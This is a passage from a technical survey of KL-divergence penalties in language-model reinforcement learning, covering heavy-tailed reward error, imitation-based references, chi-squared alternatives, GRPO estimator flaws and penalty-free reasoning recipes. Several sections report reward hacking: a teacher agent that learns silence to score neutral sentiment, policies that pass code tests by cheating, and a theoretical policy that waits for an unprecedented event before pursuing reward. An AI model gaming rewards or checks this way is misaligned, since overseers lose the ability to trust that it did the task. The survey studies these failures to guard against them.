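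The proof uses a policy that produces extreme scores slightly more often than the reference policy does. Suppose the reference scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and so scores above 10,000 with probability $10^{-12}$. A policy that scores above 10,000 one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average score by about 15 points with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. If rewards were Gaussian with variance 1, the same gain would require more than 110 nats.

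The formula for the optimum also fails for heavy-tailed rewards, because the normalizer $Z$ is infinite at every β. For a real language model, $Z$ is finite, but a few extreme scores can still dominate it.

If true quality is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference has almost the same true quality. "Catastrophic Goodhart" here means that an enormous proxy reward brings no real improvement. The policy need not be worse than the reference, so the promise of limited harm still holds in this case. But the theorem also applies to losses. If harm under the reference is heavy-tailed, with very rare but very large disasters, a policy can raise expected harm enormously with almost no divergence.

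When errors are light-tailed instead, weakening the penalty can improve true quality. If error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper bound, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that selecting for higher proxy scores can stop improving true quality when the proxy's error isn't independent of that quality. Suppose true quality is Gaussian with variance 1. The proxy has a random error of variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the answers with very high proxy scores are mediocre and have large errors, so selecting for still higher scores can't raise average quality above 1.

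Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked light-tailed, but the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found only very improbable ones with modest scores. Using the best of them 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts, so it can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

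Light-tailed errors make it harder to explain why Gao and colleagues saw a decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that responses with a large positive error also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

A reader of the forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, asked why the error should have heavier tails than true quality. The reply was that reward hacking often yields very high scores, though errors might be smaller if the reward model were as capable as the policy and continually updated. A simpler protection is a bounded reward, which cannot be heavy-tailed but can hide differences between outcomes that matter. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

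### A reference that only imitates

Cohen and colleagues question the other premise, that the reference is trustworthy. People may trust a human demonstrator, but the reference is a model trained to predict what the demonstrator does. Training makes the demonstrator's divergence from the model small, and the penalty limits the policy's divergence from the model, but together these don't keep the policy close to the demonstrator.

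For example, suppose a person never reveals passwords, and a model of that person reveals one in 0.1% of conversations. The person's divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives more probability to those with shorter programs. Each model has a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then pursues reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the imitator must give the variant some probability, which halves with each extra bit in the variant's program.

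A reward-seeking policy can use this probability by waiting for the event and then acting as the twin would. If the twin's program is 100 bits longer, the total divergence is at most 69 nats, however long the agent runs and however safely the demonstrator behaved. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

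The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer can run, and it implies danger only if near-maximal reward is harmful. To test part of the argument on a real model, the researchers used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference and the environment. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. The agent's network enforced a strict limit on KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. The researchers had also tried an ordinary KL penalty but couldn't find a good coefficient, because either the reward overwhelmed the penalty or the agent failed to learn.

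The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and mutual silence left room for many replies. Most of the divergence came at the start, since after several empty turns the language model itself predicted more of them. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

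A policy 10 nats from the reference model can do what the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent in such conversations, so the agent was probably much further from real teachers than from the reference model. They found that the agent was silent at least as often in longer conversations with the same total KL budget. A low average divergence per token can therefore be misleading, because one early change can redirect everything that follows.

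The experiment confirms that a policy can switch to simple, unhumanlike behaviour within a fairly tight KL budget. However, it used a crude reward, and the result was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. It also didn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple, since silence was simple for other reasons.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any still-plausible model of the demonstrator, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If the plausible models give an action 20%, 5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. As long as the plausible models include the correct one, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator, and the agent would sometimes have to wait for a person.

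### Chi-squared penalties

Other researchers keep the reference but change the divergence. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\parallel\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1$$

Raising an outcome's probability from one in a million to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. In the heavy-tailed example above, the exploit with a KL divergence of 0.02 has a chi-squared divergence of about a million. The average error can rise by at most the error's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This bound requires only that the error have finite variance, which is a much weaker assumption than light tails.

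Some alternatives to KL are no better. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on this distance, only actions that maximize the flawed reward become more likely.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the chi-squared idea to DPO by replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio $z$ with $z+\log z$. This one-line change combines the KL and chi-squared penalties. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty alone can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference. With the combined penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

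Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough human comparisons, the resulting policy does about as well as any policy whose responses are well represented in the reference's samples. For DPO, the number of comparisons needed can depend on the worst-represented policy the model could learn. The proof assumes the model can express the ideal policy and human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The guarantee covers only errors from too little data, so it doesn't help if labelers consistently prefer the wrong thing.

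Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider flawed rewards in general. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy that has a lower true reward than the reference policy. For example, in a traffic simulation, average speed is a proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated in ordinary driving.

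Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the chi-squared divergence between the situations the two policies visit, as well as the actions they take there. A slight turn of a steering wheel is a small change in action, but it can put a car in a ditch. In all four of their tests, on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and RLHF, their method led to higher true reward than penalizing differences in actions alone. Chi-squared penalties also tended to be less sensitive to the coefficient than KL penalties. The distinction between actions and situations matters less for a language model writing a single response, because the tokens it chooses determine the text it has reached.

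### An adversary who chooses the reward

Petersen's adversary chose the noise, while the engineer's cost function was correct. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead let an adversary choose the true reward from all those with a given correlation $r$ with the proxy. They then look for the policy with the best worst case. If $g$ is the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference, and both rewards are in standard deviations under the reference, then

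$$\text{true gain}\ge r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ compares the situations and actions of the two policies. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. With a chi-squared divergence of 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.2. With a divergence of 5, the bound is −0.4, so the policy may be worse than the reference. This is the kind of theorem the safety reading needs, because it connects divergence to true quality and states the premise that makes the connection.

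The premise is hard to satisfy because the designer must estimate the correlation without seeing the true reward. If the policy reaches situations that the reference policy never visits, the adversary can make the reward there arbitrarily low, and the guarantee no longer holds. In five simulated environments, the method of Liu and colleagues achieved better worst-case returns than that of Laidlaw and colleagues, which also uses a chi-squared penalty but relies on a single proxy.

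The KL penalty is still the usual choice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the most popular way to prevent overoptimization in RLHF as of 2026, and notes that other regularizers often disappear in the next generation of models. Part of the reason is probably that KL is easier to estimate from samples than a chi-squared divergence. If a policy is 19 nats from its reference, like the one in the 2020 summarization project, a typical response is around $e^{19}$, or 180 million, times as likely under the policy as under the reference. A few responses with still larger ratios can dominate the chi-squared average.

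## Training on checkable rewards, where the penalty is often dropped

The safety argument for the KL penalty depends on the reward being a flawed proxy. In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a learned proxy, because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run code on test cases. They use these checkers to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that earned reward only for correct answers and for following a required format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

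When an exact checker supplies the reward, there is no reward model to overoptimize, so guarding against that is no longer a reason for the KL penalty. The reasons Jaques and colleagues gave in 2016 still apply, because the model can lose other skills or settle on a few kinds of answer.

### From the reward to the loss

Most of these recipes build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced while still using a learned reward model. PPO trains a second large network to predict future reward, as a baseline for judging each response. GRPO saves this expense by sampling a group of answers to the same question, 64 in DeepSeekMath, and comparing them with each other:

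$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. In earlier RLHF code the KL penalty was part of the reward, so it would have entered this calculation. To keep the advantage simple, GRPO subtracts the penalty directly in the training objective. The penalty for each sampled token is β times

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1$$

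If a coin lands heads 25% of the time under the reference and 50% under the policy, the plain log ratio is 0.69 for heads and −0.41 for tails, while GRPO's estimate is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.14 nats, the true divergence, but GRPO's estimate is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty's weight relative to the reward depend on how much rewards vary within the group, even when β is fixed. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath. If half the answers in a group are right, the penalty equals 0.02 units of reward per nat. If only one in 64 is right, it equals 0.005.

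Moving the penalty also changed its gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out. Training software differentiates the sampled penalty as if the samples were fixed. But a change in the policy also changes how often each token comes up, and the gradient of the average divergence has to include that effect. If the code differentiates the plain log ratio, the average gradient is zero and there is no penalty at all. If it differentiates GRPO's estimate, the result is the gradient of the forward divergence, with the reference first. For a single choice, the optimal policy is then

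$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. On Todorov's coin with β = 1, this gives heads a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.27. With β = 0.1 the difference is much larger, 4.8% instead of one in 22,000.

A second error is that a separate loss for each token gives only part of the gradient of the KL penalty on a whole response. An unusual first sentence can lead into text that is unlikely under the reference model. When the penalty is part of the reward, the algorithm counts the penalty on that later text against the first sentence, but a separate loss for each token leaves it out.

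Tang and Munos found that the choice between GRPO's estimate and the correct token-level gradient hardly mattered when an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems and stayed close to its reference. But when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model whose distribution was initially far from its own, the choice mattered a great deal, and GRPO's estimate did little to reduce the divergence. They suspect that long reasoning runs, which also move far from the reference, could be affected too.

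DeepSeek later changed its estimator. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the old gradient grows without limit as the policy makes a token rarer than it is under the reference. A token that is 1,000 times rarer gets a weight of about 1,000, which makes training unstable. The new version multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Differentiating this ratio accounts for changes in how often the token comes up, which the old gradient left out, though the calculation still treats each token separately.

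### Recipes with no penalty

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the penalty. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The stated reason is that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the starting model, whereas a model learning long chains of thought can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary.

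*DAPO*'s model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained for twice as many steps. Plain GRPO reached 30%. *DAPO* lists the gains from several of its changes. The largest gain, 8 points, came from skipping questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. The list does not include removing the KL penalty, so the results show that training can succeed without the penalty but not that removing it helped.

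DAPO still had to keep the model's answers varied, which the KL penalty had helped to do. In the first runs, the sampled answers to some questions became nearly identical. PPO's clipping partly caused this, because it stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once that probability has risen by 20%. A token at 1% can then reach only 1.2% in one round of updates, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28%, which kept the answers more varied.

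*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs, followed DAPO in removing the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), on reasoning with software tools, includes the KL term in its formula but sets the coefficient to 0.0, so a KL term in a paper's formula does not always mean the penalty was active. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports two further arguments for dropping the penalty, that the model can explore more freely and that the developer saves the memory a copy of the reference would occupy.

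*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes changing the divergence instead of removing it, to counter the loss of variety. One version uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both the base model and the policy with their average. Part of this divergence is an average over the base model's answers, so it penalizes the policy when the policy stops producing them.

### Resetting the reference

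Some developers keep the penalty but replace the reference during training. One variant of DeepSeekMath did this each time it retrained the reward model. DeepSeek-R1 used a KL coefficient of 0.001 in its first stage of reinforcement learning and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The best-known version is ProRL, from 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, explains that training against a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated divergence dominates the objective.

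NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run with resets. The run started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the tasks covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. NVIDIA argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to models that have had no supervised training. Its starting model already wrote coherent reasoning, so keeping the trained model close to it had some value. NVIDIA used the penalty to keep the answers varied, stabilize training and stop the model from overfitting to spurious rewards.

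The coefficient was 0.0001, so it would take a divergence of 10,000 nats to cancel one unit of reward. GRPO's estimator may explain how so small a penalty could dominate. If the policy samples a token that it makes 10,000 times less likely than the reference does, the estimate for that token is about 9,990, and the penalty is about 1. NVIDIA did see sudden spikes in the measured divergence, and treated them as a signal to reset.

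Scores on held-out problems had worsened by the end of the first run. The researchers reset the reference and resumed with the same settings, and the scores improved again. This is the report's clearest evidence for resets, but each reset also restarted the optimizer, which turns gradients into updates, so the new reference may not explain all of the improvement. Over the whole process, accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The recipe also included DAPO's clipping and filtering, so these gains don't measure the effect of the penalty.

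In theory, resetting the reference leads to the same optimum as lowering β, as in the earlier algorithms whose reference moved with the policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two methods in RLHF. Both reached matching reward model scores, as the theory predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets, so the path of training matters as well as the optimum.

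*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the path of training can go wrong. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each answer's score changes in proportion to its current probability times the gap between its reward and the average. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 0.1, a slightly worse one has reward 0.95 and probability 0.6, and a useless one has reward 0 and probability 0.3. The first update raises the slightly worse answer's score so much more than the best answer's that the best answer becomes less likely, even though the average reward rises. Exponential reweighting never makes the best answer less likely, because it raises that answer's odds against every other.

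Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can be severe, using an example in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer. Training makes that answer exponentially rare and then takes exponentially many steps to recover it. A KL penalty towards the base model does not help, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to come close to the optimum, and a weak penalty pushes back only after the best answer has almost vanished. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty that keeps the policy near its reference, and the policy can still reach the optimum through many small moves.

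The example works only if rewards have more than two levels. If an answer is either right or wrong and there is only one question, the average reward is the probability of a right answer, so the two rise together. With many questions, the average can rise while the model gets worse at some of them, but the theorem does not cover that case. The guarantees for resets also assume a simplified model in which only the last layer learns.

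### Staying close without being told to

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether the penalty is necessary for keeping old skills by comparing GRPO without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then measured how well the models still did on unrelated tasks, such as general-knowledge questions and programming.

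Reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but weakened the old skills much more, especially when the new task was mathematics.

To find out why, the researchers set up a small problem on which they could train a network to completion. A simple network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve based on the forward divergence from the original network, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse divergence, which the usual penalty uses, explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. For the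 language models, divergence explained 71%.

Suppose the original network labels a picture of a 4 as "4" with probability 0.5, as "6" with probability 0.1 and as some odd digit otherwise. If any even label is rewarded, the network can get the full reward by dropping the odd labels and keeping the five-to-one odds between "4" and "6", a divergence of 0.5 nats from the original. Fitting a supervised dataset that labels every such picture "6" requires a divergence of 2.3 nats. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised labels that made the divergence as small as possible, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's results.

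The advantage therefore comes from reinforcement learning's use of the model's own answers, which mostly strengthens things the model already does. A variant that learned only from its correct answers stayed about as close to the original model. The paper also proves that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the successful policy with the smallest divergence from the starting model. This policy is the reference conditioned on passing, which KL-penalized training also approaches as β goes to zero.

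So a developer can drop the penalty and still get much of its intended benefit, as long as the model learns from its own samples. The experiments did not add a penalty, so they don't show whether one would have reduced forgetting further. The correlation is also not guaranteed to hold, since InstructGPT got worse on reading tests and even a very strong penalty did not fully reverse the losses. Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for why divergence on a new task damages old skills, and they tested no models of frontier size.

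### Checkers that can be fooled

A checker removes the reward-hacking argument for the penalty only if it is exact. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes checkers as exact in mathematics and code but as proxies nearly everywhere else, where developers rely on written rubrics or another model's judgement. Even in code, test cases can miss an error. To measure the effect of inexact checkers, the researchers built tasks with an exact reward for both a decision and the reason for it, then trained policies on deliberately degraded versions of that reward. In every replication, training on one of these versions led to a lower true reward than training on the exact one.

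In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that what a developer observes during such training is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. They propose auditing some answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training.

A KL penalty contains no information about correctness either, but it can help when the reference solves a problem honestly more often than it cheats. Suppose the reference solves a programming problem honestly in 1% of attempts and passes the tests by cheating in 0.1%. Both earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the ten-to-one odds in favour of honest solutions. On a harder problem, the reference might never find an honest solution but still cheat in 0.1% of attempts. Cheating is then the only way to pass, and at β = 0.001 the penalty for always cheating is only 0.007, against a reward of 1.

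DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with checkers and, for general requests, learned reward models. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, which the KL penalty evidently wasn't enough to prevent.

### Readable reasoning

A model can reach a correct answer through reasoning that people find hard to read. R1-Zero mixed languages in its chains of thought, mainly English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. They also used a KL penalty, but it is poorly suited to preventing language mixing because its reference changes every 400 steps, and any mixing the policy has picked up by then becomes part of the reference.

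DeepSeek-V3.2 kept the language reward and found that a change in sampling also helped, and neither measure depends on a KL penalty. During training, the model samples only from the more likely tokens at each step, and the update uses the same restricted set.

### Published and unpublished settings

The published coefficients differ widely:

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | Replaced with each new reward model, in one variant |
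| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | Replaced when scores worsened or stopped improving |
| *DAPO* | 0 | None |
| *DeepTool* | 0 | None |

These numbers are only roughly comparable, because the recipes scale rewards and estimate the divergence differently. Huang and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that leading open recipes show little consensus even on which objective to optimize.

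Developers disclose less about some of the most capable systems. *DAPO*, released in March 2025, complained that OpenAI's o1 announcement and DeepSeek's R1 report concealed key details of training. The current version of the R1 report gives the penalty coefficient and the reset interval. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says that the best penalty strength differs between domains and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics, but its account of the method gives no values.
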